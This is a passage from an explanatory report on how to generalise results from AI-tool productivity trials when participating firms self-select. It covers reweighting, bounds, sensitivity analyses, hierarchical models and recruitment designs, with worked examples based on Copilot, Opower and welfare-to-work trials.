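The researchers would see no sign of this problem in the trial. The weighted sample has exactly the right 20/80 mix, and each of the eight low-gain volunteers gained 10%. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a review of the same problem in genetics, concludes that researchers cannot verify from data that they have measured everything that determines participation. It describes weights for UK Biobank, a health database of volunteers, that brought the sample close to the British census. This is reassuring for the variables compared, but the volunteers could still be unusual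 in other ways.

Finding the missing trait would show the researchers which firms the trial provides no evidence about, though they still couldn't estimate the effect for all 100. Perhaps the firms that gain nothing do mostly manual work. Once the researchers record the type of work, they can see that no such firm joined, so the overlap assumption fails. Hotz and colleagues recommend dropping such groups from the target. The estimate for the remaining 60 firms is then 13.3%. This is further from the 8% average for all 100 firms than the 12% estimate was, but it is correct for those 60, and the researchers can report that the trial provides no evidence about the other 40.

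### Tests against known answers

Where several places have run the same trial, researchers can test these methods by predicting one place's result from the others and comparing the prediction with the actual result. For Opower's letters, regression adjustment made the forecast worse than no adjustment.

Hotz and colleagues used four American programmes from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore. In a typical quarter before the programme, about 16% of the Arkansas group had a job, compared with as many as 30% in Baltimore, and the cost per trainee ranged from $118 to $953. To ensure overlap between the groups, the researchers kept only women whose children were all at least six years old, because some programmes had enrolled hardly any women with younger children.

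The researchers began with the women who had lost the lottery. These women received no services from the programmes, so any gap remaining after adjustment had to come from differences between people or places. To predict the earnings of 519 of them in San Diego, for example, the researchers matched each one to the woman elsewhere who was most similar on 12 traits, including earnings in each of the previous four quarters. They then used regression to correct for the remaining differences.

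The adjustment removed many of the differences between places for women who had worked in the previous year, but it worked less well for women who hadn't. This is probably because a work history reflects things nobody recorded directly, such as health, contacts and the state of the local job market, while women with no recent earnings look alike in the data. Predictions for women who received training were about as good as those for women who did not.

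An AI trial has something similar to a work history if it records what each person did before the tool arrived. The Copilot trial had data on workers' earlier hours on email and in meetings, and the coding trials had data on developers' earlier output. But Allcott warns that predicting what people do without a programme is different from predicting how much the programme changes it. Electricity use without Opower's letters depends largely on the weather, so predicting it accurately shows little about how much the letters will save. Similarly, a model might accurately forecast a department's email hours without Copilot and still be badly wrong about how many Copilot would save.

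Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, ran a much larger test with 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The studies covered 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites, treated one as the study and the other as the target, and adjusted for participants' political ideology, gender, age, education and income. They used a doubly robust method and entropy balancing.

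They then calculated a range that should contain the target site's result 95% of the time. With either method, the ranges contained it less often than that. In some cases they did worse than unadjusted ranges, because the methods underestimated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the target either. The laboratories in these experiments were all trying to do exactly the same thing, whereas AI rollouts at different companies can't be assumed to be the same.

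Jin and colleagues also found that, once both were standardized, the unmeasured differences between sites were usually smaller than the measured ones and tended to be larger where the measured ones were larger. Researchers can therefore use the measured differences to decide how much to widen the range. In most cases, ranges built this way contained the target result about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than ranges based on worst-case assumptions.

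This pattern makes sense when sites differ by accident. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to such settings, although a smaller dataset with deliberately varied groups of participants showed a similar pattern. Firms that join an AI trial because they expect to gain differ systematically from other firms, and their unmeasured advantage could be large even if they are typical in size and sector.

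Adjustment did better in a different set of trials. Jin and colleagues cite work by Holger Kern and colleagues, who found that adjusted estimates in those trials were right on average across sites. Errors that cancel out across sites may be tolerable for someone forecasting a national total, but the estimate for a single company can still be wrong.

### Who the workers are and where they work

To measure how much of the difference between sites comes from the people there, Lu and colleagues reweighted each site in a series of welfare-to-work trials to the same mix of people. Any remaining variation had to come from something else, such as the local economy or how the site ran its programme. According to Jin and colleagues, differences in the mix of people explained less than 10% of the gaps between sites.

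Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, reached a similar conclusion using census data on 166 repetitions of one natural experiment around the world. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, which lets economists estimate how family size affects parents' work. When the researchers predicted the result in one place from the results in others, accounting for the traits of places reduced the errors more than accounting for the traits of individuals.

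In AI trials, worker traits are much easier to adjust for than firm traits. A trial at one company can show how the gain varies with workers' experience or job title, but not how it varies with company size, management or security policy. Hotz and colleagues note that a variable that takes only one value at a location automatically fails the overlap condition, however many people the study includes.

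Researchers can reweight a company's results to match another company's mix of work, but they can't adjust for conditions that every developer in the study shared. The software company with the goal of doubling output gained 44% in newer code repositories and 12% in older ones. A bank that does a tenth of its work in newer repositories could reweight those gains to get 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 12, or about 15%, though the 12% is itself uncertain. But every developer He and colleagues studied had a public target and unlimited spending on AI tools, so researchers can't tell from the company's records what would happen without them.

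Adding one more company helps less than it might seem. Suppose two partner firms score 3 and 4 out of 5 for management and have productivity gains of 8% and 12%. A straight line through these points predicts no gain for a firm that scores 1. The line fits perfectly only because any two points lie on a line, and it attributes the effects of every other difference between the firms to management.

Hotz and colleagues suggest studying several locations, choosing ones as similar as possible to the target, and collecting data on people's past outcomes, which tend to reflect local conditions. With the 66 firms in the Copilot trial, researchers could adjust for a few firm traits at once, but they could not adjust the result to cover small businesses because the trial had none.

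### Data for reweighting AI trials

Researchers need to measure the same trait in the same way at the partner firms and across the target population. For basic traits of American firms, the population data already exist. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) used a government survey sent to 850,000 firms, 69% of which responded. They linked the answers to administrative records, which left 474,000 firms, and weighted these to represent more than 4 million. The data include each firm's size, industry and age, and its use of cloud computing and digital records. Cloud computing and digital records look especially useful for reweighting, because firms that used AI relied on them more heavily.

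The researchers also have to decide whether to estimate the gain for the average firm or the average worker. Suppose 90 small firms with 10 staff each gain 2%, and ten large firms with 1,000 staff each gain 12%. The average gain is 3% per firm but about 11% per worker. A small-business agency would want the 3%, and a forecaster of national output would want something closer to the 11%. The choice matters for AI because large firms are more likely to use it.

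Data on management quality, which may explain much of the difference in Copilot use between firms, are harder to obtain. Economists have standard questionnaires for scoring it, but scores for the wider population are useful only if the partner firms have answered the same questions. That would be easy to arrange before a trial but awkward afterwards.

A firm's own data and technical staff may also matter. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues are linking government surveys of firms' AI use to workers' tax records. They find that in-house data, talent and AI research are important for adoption. Workers in jobs exposed to AI gained relative to others on average, particularly where firms did their own AI research rather than buying a finished product. Partner firms that build their own tools could therefore be a poor guide to firms that buy them.

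The survey by Bick and colleagues shows how many workers in each occupation use generative AI, and for which tasks. A researcher could use it to check whether a trial's users resemble users nationally. This comparison doesn't cover workers who have never tried AI, and most trials recorded too little about individuals to make it. In the Copilot trial, Dillon and colleagues couldn't compare subgroups because they had the department or job title of too few workers.

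### AI studies that have reweighted

No published trial of an AI tool inside companies appears to have reweighted its result to firms in general. Reweighting by worker characteristics is easier, and some papers include enough detail for a reader to do it. In the Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an AI assistant raised scores on a business task by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated participants and by 0.83 among more-educated ones. Less-educated participants made up 44% of the sample, so the average gain was about 1.01. If the gains for each group stayed the same, the average would be 1.16 in a population where 80% of people are less educated and 0.87 in an office where 10% are.

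These estimates are still affected by the other ways the experiment selected participants. Participants belonged to survey panels and needed a personal computer, a requirement that excluded slightly more of the less-educated group. Only 65% of the eligible people who started the experiment finished it. Giving less-educated participants more weight can't show how much the assistant would help people without a computer.

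Surveys about AI reweight their results more often than trials do. Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their survey of executives, and the average barely changed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) goes further, because its researchers knew the field, publications, citations, career length and previous engagement with AI of everyone they had contacted, including those who never replied. They used these traits to estimate the chance of replying separately within each field, and allowed the traits to interact. Most AI trials have no data on previous engagement with AI for the people who stay out. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, including a similar variable nearly doubled the estimated time saving.

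Reweighting can greatly change a conclusion about AI. Economists increasingly use records of chatbot conversations to judge which occupations AI affects most, but a chatbot's users are not a random sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted such records to match the number of Americans in each occupation. This adjustment shrank estimates of how employment changed in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release by 42% to 93%. Switching from one platform's records to another's had changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9 before the adjustment, and one vendor's consumer and business records gave estimates with opposite signs.

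Reweighting a chatbot's users by employment figures can correct for having too many programmers and too few nurses, but not for differences between nurses who use the chatbot and nurses who don't. Yin and Ogut treat this selection within occupations as a separate source of error and report a range of possible values instead of a single corrected number.

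## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Researchers can report a range for a trial's effect when an unrecorded trait might matter, as Yin and Ogut did for their chatbot data. *Bounds* are the lowest and highest values an effect could take, given the data and stated assumptions. A *sensitivity analysis* shows how an estimate changes as one of its assumptions becomes less true.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate bounds with almost no assumptions about the people or firms that researchers can't observe. In the 100-firm example, 18 firms joined the trial and gained 13.3% on average, and nobody knows what the other 82 would have gained. The average across all 100 is

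0.18 × 13.3% + 0.82 × (average gain of the firms that declined)

Suppose an AI assistant could not plausibly lower a firm's output by more than 10% or raise it by more than 30%. The volunteers contribute 2.4 points to the average and the decliners contribute between −8.2 and +24.6 points, so the average for all 100 firms lies between −5.8% and +27%. That range includes the true figure of 8%, but it is wide enough to include both a large loss and a large gain.

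The range is 32.8 points wide, which is the share of firms that declined (0.82) times the 40 points between the worst and best plausible effects. Studying more workers at the 18 volunteer firms would not narrow it. If 80 of the 100 firms had joined, the range would be 8 points wide.

### Adding assumptions about the decliners

Researchers can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions. They might assume that the firms that declined would gain no more on average than the volunteers, because firms that expect to benefit are more eager to join. They might also assume that AI would not reduce average productivity at the firms that declined, because staff can ignore a tool that doesn't help them.

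| Assumption about the 82 decliners' average gain | Lowest overall average | Highest overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Between −10% and +30% | −5.8% | 27.0% |
| Also no higher than the volunteers' average | −5.8% | 13.3% |
| Also not below zero | 2.4% | 13.3% |

With both extra assumptions, the range implies that the assistant raises output on average. Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) used similar assumptions to help bound the average effect of Job Corps, an American job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. They assumed that some groups would do at least as well on average as others, and they note that the data can indicate which group does better. A trial of volunteer firms provides less evidence on this because it has no results for the firms that declined.

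The assumption that decliners gain no more than volunteers would have been wrong for METR's developers, some of whom refused to take part because they thought they gained so much from AI. Such an error can produce a range that excludes the true average. In the earlier variation on the example, where mostly low-gain firms volunteer, the 42 volunteers gain 5.7% on average, so the assumption implies that the average for all 100 firms is at most 5.7%. But the 58 decliners would gain 9.7%, and the true average is still 8%.

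The assumption that nobody loses on average can also be wrong. In the Kenyan trial of an AI mentor, the owners of weaker businesses did about 8% worse with it. A study that recruited only strong performers and assumed that everyone else would do no worse with AI would have missed this loss.

### The break-even point

Researchers can also calculate how large a loss among the decliners would overturn the trial's conclusion. In the 100-firm example, the volunteers contribute 2.4 points, so the overall effect is zero if the other 82 firms lose an average of 2.9% (2.4 ÷ 0.82). This calculation doesn't require any limits on how large an effect can be. People who know the industry can then debate whether firms that stayed out would lose about 3% of their output by using the assistant.

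Zero is often the wrong threshold, because buying and introducing a tool costs money. If a government would subsidise the assistant only for an average gain of at least 5%, the decliners would need to gain (5 − 2.4) ÷ 0.82, or 3.2%. They would gain 6.8%, so the subsidy would be worthwhile.

The conclusion is fragile when few firms take part. If only two of the 100 firms had joined and gained the same 13.3%, an average loss of 0.3% among the other 98 would cancel out their gain.

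### A grid of correlations

Worst-case bounds treat every possible average for the decliners as equally worth reporting. List suggests showing how the result depends on ρ, the correlation between a firm's gain and its propensity to join. His formula, which earlier gave the bias for a known true effect, also works in reverse:

average effect = measured effect − ρ × σ × λ(p)

The trial supplies the measured effect and the participation rate p, which determines λ. Researchers have to estimate or assume σ, the standard deviation of gains across firms, and then try a range of values for ρ.

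In the 100-firm example, σ is 6 points and λ is about 1.46. The estimate is 13.3% if ρ is zero, 10.7% if ρ is 0.3 and 8.1% if ρ is 0.6. If ρ is −0.3, meaning that firms with smaller gains are more likely to join, the estimate rises to 16%. Even if ρ is 1, the estimate is 4.6%, so sorting would not remove the whole effect at any value of ρ.

That reassurance depends on the formula's bell-curve assumption and on σ, which researchers would not know. If they assumed a σ of 12 points instead of 6, a ρ of about 0.76 would reduce the effect to zero.

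### Using measured selection as a guide

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, use the selection that researchers can measure to judge how much the unmeasured kind might matter. Researchers first adjust the trial's result for measured differences between participants and the target population. The size of that adjustment is the bias from measured traits. They then multiply it by a number called Ψ (psi):

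total bias ≈ Ψ × bias from measured traits

Ψ is 1 if unmeasured traits add no bias, 2 if they add as much bias as the measured traits in the same direction, and below 1 if they add bias in the opposite direction. Researchers can't calculate Ψ from the data, so they report results for the values they find plausible.

Andrews and Oster's example resembles an AI trial inside a single company. A Chinese call centre offered to let its staff work from home, and about half volunteered. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a lottery to decide which eligible volunteers could do so. The volunteers had longer commutes than eligible staff in general (112 minutes against 97) and were more likely to have children. Working from home raised a measure of job performance by 0.271, and adjusting for these differences raised the estimate to 0.289. With Ψ between 1 and 2, the effect for all eligible staff is between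 0.289 and 0.309. It would be zero only if Ψ were −14.7, meaning that unmeasured traits caused a far larger bias than the measured ones, in the opposite direction. Andrews and Oster find the result convincing because the measured traits include commuting time and children, which probably matter a lot in deciding whether to work from home.

The method also does fairly well in the earlier example of a missing trait. Reweighting lowered the estimate from 15.6% to 12%, so the bias from the measured trait is 3.6 points. Values of Ψ between 1 and 2 then give a range from 12% down to 8.4%. The true average of 8% is just outside this range because the true Ψ is about 2.1.

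This method works badly when the measured traits have little to do with why people take part. In the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) survey, which compared staff with and without Copilot licences, adjusting for ordinary traits raised the estimated time saving only from 10 to 11 minutes. Using only those traits and allowing Ψ to be as high as 2 would have put the saving at 12 minutes at most, but DWP found 19 after adjusting for interest in AI.

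Andrews and Oster derived their approximation for weak selection, where traits only slightly change the chance of taking part. Selection is stronger than that in a trial that recruits large companies keen to adopt AI early, so the trial's Ψ range is a rough guide at best.

### Limits on how wrong the weights can be

Reweighted estimates need a different kind of check, because an unmeasured trait makes the weights wrong. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, limit the error in each weight to a factor of Γ (gamma). If Γ is 2, the correct weight for any participant could be anything from half to twice the calculated one. The method then finds the highest and lowest average effects that weights within these limits can produce.

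Suppose a trial includes ten equally weighted small firms, five of which gained 12% and five 4%, for an average of 8%. If Γ is 2 and the small firms' total weight stays fixed, the highest possible average is 10%, reached by giving the firms that gained 12% three times the weight of the others. Reversing the weights gives the lowest average, 6%.

Keeping the total fixed matters because the share of small firms in the population is known. Without that restriction, the computer could also give small firms as a group too much or too little weight, which would widen the range unnecessarily. Nie and colleagues say that unrestricted ranges are often too wide to support a meaningful conclusion, so they allow only weights that match the population's known averages.

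Nie and colleagues tested this on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, using separate trials in Los Angeles and Riverside counties to predict the programme's effect on incomes in the other county. The restriction narrowed the ranges considerably, and the ranges included the other county's actual result once Γ was large enough. This is only mild support, because almost any range will include the right answer if it is wide enough, and nobody knows the right value of Γ in advance. They suggest trying many values and asking experts which are realistic.

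However large Γ is, changing the weights can't produce an effect that no participant had. In the missing-trait example, every volunteer gained at least 10%, so no weights could give the true average of 8%. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes a way around this, at the price of assuming that the unmeasured trait changes the effect by a constant amount. The bias is then

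how much the trait changes the effect × how much more common the trait is in the weighted sample than in the population

Suppose the trait is doing little manual work, and it adds 10 points to a firm's gain. All the volunteers have it, but only 60% of the 100 firms do. The bias is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 points, which is the gap between the 12% estimate and the true 8%. A researcher who suspected that manual work mattered could use official statistics to find how common it is, and would have to guess only how much it reduces the gain.

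Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, avoids that assumption and expresses the bias of a weighted estimate as

bias = r × √(variance of weights × R² ÷ (1 − R²) × variance of gains)

R² is the share of the variation in the correct weights that comes from the missing trait, and r is the correlation between the errors in the weights and people's gains. If the errors are unrelated to gains, r is zero and there is no bias, however wrong the weights are. Researchers can calculate the variance of the weights, put an upper limit on the variance of the gains, and then vary R² and r.

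Huang summarises the result as a *robustness value* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in both the gains and the correct weights that the errors would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. In her example, the job-training study with 16 sites, she reweighted 636 women from the Omaha site to resemble the women at the other 15. The estimated effect on earnings was $1,360, with a robustness value of 0.41.

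It is hard to say whether 0.41 is high, so Huang compares it with measured traits by leaving each one out of the weights. Race has the largest influence. Omitting another trait as important as race would bias the estimate by about $630, so an omitted trait would have to be more than twice as important as race to erase the effect.

Reweighting Omaha's results gave an estimate of $1,360, fairly close to the actual average effect of $1,250 at the other 15 sites. But Omaha's unweighted result was $1,110, so with reweighting the estimate went from $140 too low to $110 too high. All 16 sites had agreed to take part, so the test provides no evidence about the sites that refused.

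### People who drop out after the lottery

Economists often use the bounds in Lee (2008), *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, but these deal with people who drop out of the data after randomization. Lee wanted to know whether Job Corps raised wages. A lottery decided who could enter, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job.

His solution is to remove the surplus from the group with more results. Suppose 100 workers receive an AI assistant and 100 do not, and 90 of the first group and 81 of the second report their output. Removing the nine most productive of the 90 and comparing the remaining 81 with the control group gives the lowest possible effect. Removing the nine least productive instead gives the highest. The true effect on people who would have reported their output either way lies between the two, apart from chance error, as long as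 the assistant did not discourage anyone from reporting.

The resulting ranges can be very narrow. For wages 90 weeks after the lottery, Lee's range was 4.2% to 4.3%, although wages were missing for about 54% of people. Four years after the lottery, his method ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, whereas worst-case bounds ran from −75% to +80%.

Lee's method works so well because the lottery shows how many extra people are in one group. Studies of volunteer firms lack this comparison because firms that decline never enter the lottery. Lee's method could help with tasks that METR's developers abandoned after being assigned to do them without AI, but not with tasks they never submitted or developers who refused to join.

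### Predicting the next site

When several places have run similar trials, the variation between their results indicates how different the next one might be. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, analysed seven randomized trials of small loans with a *hierarchical model*, which has two levels:

measured effect at a site = true effect at that site + chance error

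true effect at a site = average effect across sites + that site's own difference

The model assumes that chance errors and differences between sites follow bell curves. Each trial has a margin of error, so the model can estimate how much of the variation in results is noise. For microcredit, Meager found that about 60% of the variation was noise. The average effects were small and uncertain, around 5% of what households without the extra access to loans earned or spent.

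The model also gives a range for a new site by treating it as another draw from the same bell curve. If the average is reliable, about 95% of sites should fall within two standard deviations of it. Opower's 111 trials had an average saving of 1.31% and a standard deviation of about 0.41 points after removing noise, so a new site would probably save between 0.5% and 2.1%. The wide range in the meta-analysis of AI and programmers comes from a similar calculation.

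With only seven trials, the average is also uncertain, which widens the range further. Meager's estimate of the average effect on profit varied by more than a factor of two depending on whether she left out Bosnia or Mongolia. According to VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit*, uncertainty about the next setting is larger than it would be if the effect were the same everywhere. Researchers who combine trials by assuming one common effect will therefore be too confident about a new site.

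Even the wider range applies only to sites like the ones studied. Andrews and Oster note that Meager's approach treats observed and future sites as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, there is no reason to expect a larger effect at one than at another. Opower's sites were not exchangeable. A hierarchical model based on the first ten would have centred its forecast on about 1.7%, but the later sites averaged 1.26%. The few microfinance lenders that take part in trials are not typical of the rest either.

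A hierarchical model would suit the 66 firms in the Copilot trial, because each firm ran its own lottery. The model could predict a range of savings for a 67th firm that Microsoft's marketing team recruited in the same way. The prediction would not extend to a firm that turned the team down, because such a firm is not drawn from the same group.

### An example with Microsoft 365 Copilot

We can apply List's grid to firms that declined the Copilot trial, but we have to assume most of its inputs. The measured effect is 1.3 fewer hours of email a week for each worker offered a licence. Dillon and colleagues do not report how many firms the marketing team approached. If one in ten agreed, λ is 1.75.

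Average use at the trial's 66 firms ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks. If firms' average use follows a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 15 points, a little over a third of the 41% mean. This suggests a σ of about 0.5 hours if time savings are proportional to use. The firms that declined may be more varied, so the table also shows a σ of 1 hour.

| Assumed ρ | Average saving if σ is 0.5 hours | Average saving if σ is 1 hour |
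|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 0 | 1.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 0.3 | 1.0 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.9 hours | 0.4 hours |

Opower's early sites imply a ρ of about 0.5, and List's value for modest sorting is 0.3. A negative ρ would be plausible if the keenest firms had skipped the trial and bought licences for everyone. Across these assumptions, the average saving among the firms approached ranges from 0.4 to 1.8 hours. A licence that is clearly worth buying at 1.8 hours might not be at 0.4.

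The table covers only firms that Microsoft's marketing team approached, and it leaves out the margin of error in the 1.3 hours.

### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A manager may reasonably complain that a range from 0.4 to 1.8 hours doesn't settle anything, but worst-case bounds are much wider. If one firm in ten agreed to take part and the others could save anything from nothing to all of the 11.7 hours a week that workers spent on email, the average saving would be between 8 minutes and nearly 11 hours a week. That range is only slightly narrower than the 0 to 11.7 hours that could be assumed without a trial.

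For this reason, worst-case bounds will rarely help with AI trials, where most firms approached have probably declined. A break-even calculation based on the same data is more useful. If a licence is worth buying when it saves 30 minutes a week, and one firm in ten joined, the firms that declined would need to save an average of about 25 minutes a week. A manager at one of those firms can judge whether that is likely, perhaps after a short test.

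Researchers can narrow a range by assuming more, but the narrower range is only as credible as the extra assumptions. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, used the seven microcredit trials to show both points. They predicted the effect on household revenue in one country from the trials in the other six. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the researchers wanted to account for nine features of the lending environment, such as interest rates, loan sizes and combinations of these. Many different explanations therefore fit the data equally well.

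Adding assumptions one at a time narrowed the range. The first limited how much any feature could matter, the second was that higher interest rates don't make loans more beneficial, and the third was that no combination of features matters more than any single feature. For Bosnia, the third assumption cut the width of the range from about 4,390 units of revenue to 90, leaving a range of 37 to 127, which included the actual effect of 80. For Morocco, where the actual effect was almost the same, the range was still −1,653 to 4,763 under all three assumptions.

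The contrast is informative because Morocco's lending terms differed from the other countries' mostly in ways that the other trials couldn't assess. A single forecast for each country would have hidden that. But the narrow Bosnian range depended heavily on the last assumption. When Boyarsky and colleagues limited each combination only by the features that made it up, they could no longer tell whether the effect was positive. Allowing for chance error widened the Bosnian range to between −1,070 and 1,407. In four of the seven ways they divided the data, no explanation satisfied all the assumptions.

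The equivalent assumption in an AI trial would be that company size matters more than the combination of size and industry. That seems reasonable in general, but few people would rely on it to set a company's software budget.

Methods that correct for selection can also produce ranges that are wide and wrong. List cites work by Deniz Dutz and colleagues, who compared a survey with administrative records covering the whole population and found that standard corrections often performed poorly. An earlier version, *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021), obtained narrower ranges that were closer to the truth with a model that used randomly varied incentives to take part. List argues that because corrections can perform poorly, researchers should be open about what a volunteer sample can support, but should still do the analysis.

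A range is often wide because of missing information that would be easy to provide. For example, Microsoft's marketing team presumably knows how many firms it approached for the Copilot trial. If half of them had joined instead of the assumed tenth, λ would fall from 1.75 to 0.80, and the table's range of 0.4 to 1.8 hours would shrink to 0.9 to 1.5.

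## Recruiting firms so that results generalize

Anyone planning an AI trial can reduce this uncertainty by recruiting firms differently, or at least by recording how recruitment went. Keeping that record is the easiest step, and most of the others depend on it.

### A table of who joined and who refused

Journals expect experimental papers to include a balance table, which shows whether the treatment and control groups were alike before the experiment. List recommends a *selection table*, which compares the people or firms that joined with everyone invited and gives the participation rate, overall and for subgroups where possible. For an AI trial that approached 400 firms, the table might contain these invented figures.

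| | Firms approached | Firms that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 400 | 40 |
| Median number of staff | 300 | 2,000 |
| In software, finance or professional services | 25% | 60% |
| Already paying for an AI tool | 30% | 70% |
| Managers picked the workers | n/a | 50% |
| Workers volunteered | n/a | 35% |
| Researchers picked the workers at random | n/a | 15% |

One firm in ten joined, but the rate was 23% among firms that already paid for AI (28 of 120) and only 4% among the others (12 of 280). With List's illustrative values, selection on gains would bias the estimate by about 39% for firms with AI and 64% for those without, so the trial would provide the weakest evidence about firms buying their first AI tool.

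Recruiters should also record why each firm refused, because the reason helps show whether that firm would gain more or less from AI than the firms that joined the study. They have to start with the first e-mail, because the reasons would be hard to reconstruct a year later.

List calls similarity on recorded traits a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, since the firms' gains could still differ.

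### Inviting firms at random

Researchers could draw firms at random from a business register instead of approaching a vendor's contacts. They would usually use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the register into groups, such as small and large firms in each industry, and drawing separately from each. This guards against a sample with no small retailers, for example.

Education researchers have debated how to recruit representative sites for longer than AI researchers have, because their trials are known to recruit unrepresentative ones. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites research showing that American trials have favoured school districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. Olsen and Orr proposed stratified random sampling as a remedy.

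Random invitations don't prevent refusals. In the 100-firm example, half of the high-gain firms and a tenth of the low-gain firms agree to take part. If researchers invited firms at random from a larger population with the same mix and the same refusal rates, the estimated gain would still be about 13.3%. Stratified recruitment helps if researchers can tell the two types apart and replace each refusal with another firm of the same type. To recruit two high-gain and eight low-gain firms, they would need to invite about four high-gain and 80 low-gain firms. The estimate would then be 8%, but recruiting ten firms would take about 84 invitations.

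Replacing firms that decline restores the mix of recorded types, but the replacements are still firms that agreed to take part. Random invitations may still be worthwhile when many firms decline. IES's *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary*, a summary of research funded by the US Institute of Education Sciences, describes simulations that drew repeated samples of schools and preschool centres from real data. Random selection produced less bias and smaller errors than hand-picking sites, even when a large share declined. So did balanced selection, in which researchers choose sites so that the sample's average traits match the population's. Firms could have stronger reasons than schools to refuse, so the improvement may not be as large for them.

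Opower's results also favoured choosing sites at random, but the evaluators of American job training planned a random sample and never got one.

### Choosing a few firms to stand for many

When the budget covers only two or three firms, a random draw can easily produce an unrepresentative set, and deliberate choice may do better. In *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024), Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues treat the choice as a *k-median problem*, which planners use to decide where to put warehouses. The planner opens at most *k* warehouses and connects each customer to the nearest one, keeping the total distance as small as possible. Here the warehouses are the trial sites, the customers are the places where the policy might apply, and the distance between two sites is the largest plausible difference between their treatment effects.

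In a hypothetical group of six firms, 10%, 20%, 30%, 70%, 80% and 90% of staff work at a desk. The gain from an AI assistant could differ by up to one percentage point for every ten-point difference in desk work. If researchers run trials at the 20% and 80% firms, the gain at each of the other four differs from the gain at the nearest trial firm by at most one point, so the differences total at most 4 points. If they instead accept the two most eager volunteers, at 80% and 90%, the differences could total 19 points.

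Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, when effects can vary a lot between sites, the choice of sites with the smallest total gap also minimizes the worst-case loss from wrong decisions about adoption. Each firm should then rely only on the trial nearest to it, because averaging several trials would reduce chance error but include results from less similar firms. If effects were the same everywhere, the best choice would be the sites that give the most precise estimates. In an application with 41 sites, finding the best set of up to ten took a laptop a few seconds.

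Other methods differ mainly in how they connect trial sites to places outside the trial. Egami and Lee's *synthetic purposive sampling* picks sites whose weighted average traits resemble those of the places of interest, so a small firm and a large one could together represent a medium-sized one. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, choose sites using prior beliefs about how effects vary, which can draw on earlier experiments. A researcher with a specific worry, such as that AI will help less at firms with badly organised data, could use the method in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), which chooses sites to protect against a threat specified in advance.

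Researchers have to decide which traits make two firms similar, and nobody knows much about that for AI. Allcott's household data led him in the wrong direction on Opower, and a distance measure built on the same traits would have misled him too. The methods also choose only among available firms, so if those are all enthusiastic about AI, the selected firms will be too.

### Paying people to join, at random

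Higher payments might persuade reluctant firms to take part, but the Norwegian survey by Dutz and colleagues shows that a higher participation rate can come with more bias. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited 10,000 adults, drawn at random from the whole population, to answer questions about work during the first Covid lockdown. The analysis covers the 92% who were invited to answer online. Statistics Norway randomly assigned these people a chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. About 46% of those with no chance of winning responded, compared with 52% of those with a 10% chance.

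Government registers showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied. Before the lockdown, participants who were offered no incentive earned 18% more than the population average, and those offered the best odds earned 30% more. After the lockdown, 58% of the best-odds group had a job, almost the same as the 57% of the whole population who had one before it. An analyst comparing those two figures would have missed the actual 7-point fall in employment.

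Standard corrections did not fix the problem. Reweighting by the traits of people's home districts barely changed the results. Reweighting by age, sex, immigration status and schooling often made them worse, and in the group with the best odds it raised the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

The randomly assigned prize offers reveal bias even without register data. The groups were alike when invited, so if taking part had nothing to do with the answers, their answers would match apart from chance. But 7.5% of participants who were offered no prize had applied for unemployment benefit, compared with 10.4% of those offered the best odds. Multiplying by the response rates shows that people who took part and had applied made up 3.4% and 5.4% of everyone invited. The extra 2 points came from the roughly 6% of people persuaded by the prize, so about a third of them had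 applied. Dutz and colleagues found no significant difference between these people and the other participants in age, sex, immigration status or schooling, which is why reweighting couldn't correct the bias.

Reminder e-mails and prizes changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. The researchers infer that some people saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. An AI trial has the same two groups, since one company's lawyers may reject the proposal while another company never reads the invitation in its general inbox. Money may persuade the first company, and a phone call might be enough for the second.

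Researchers running an AI trial could randomize the fee they offer firms in the same way. If 10% join for an ordinary fee and gain 12% on average, while 20% join for a generous fee and gain 9%, the firms that needed the larger fee gained an average of (20 × 9 − 10 × 12) ÷ 10 = 6%. Researchers could use the difference between 12% and 6% to estimate how gains fall as firms become more reluctant to join. The extra payment should be cash, because free training or support could itself raise the gain. The method assumes that a higher fee doesn't deter any firm, and it provides no direct evidence about firms that would refuse any fee.

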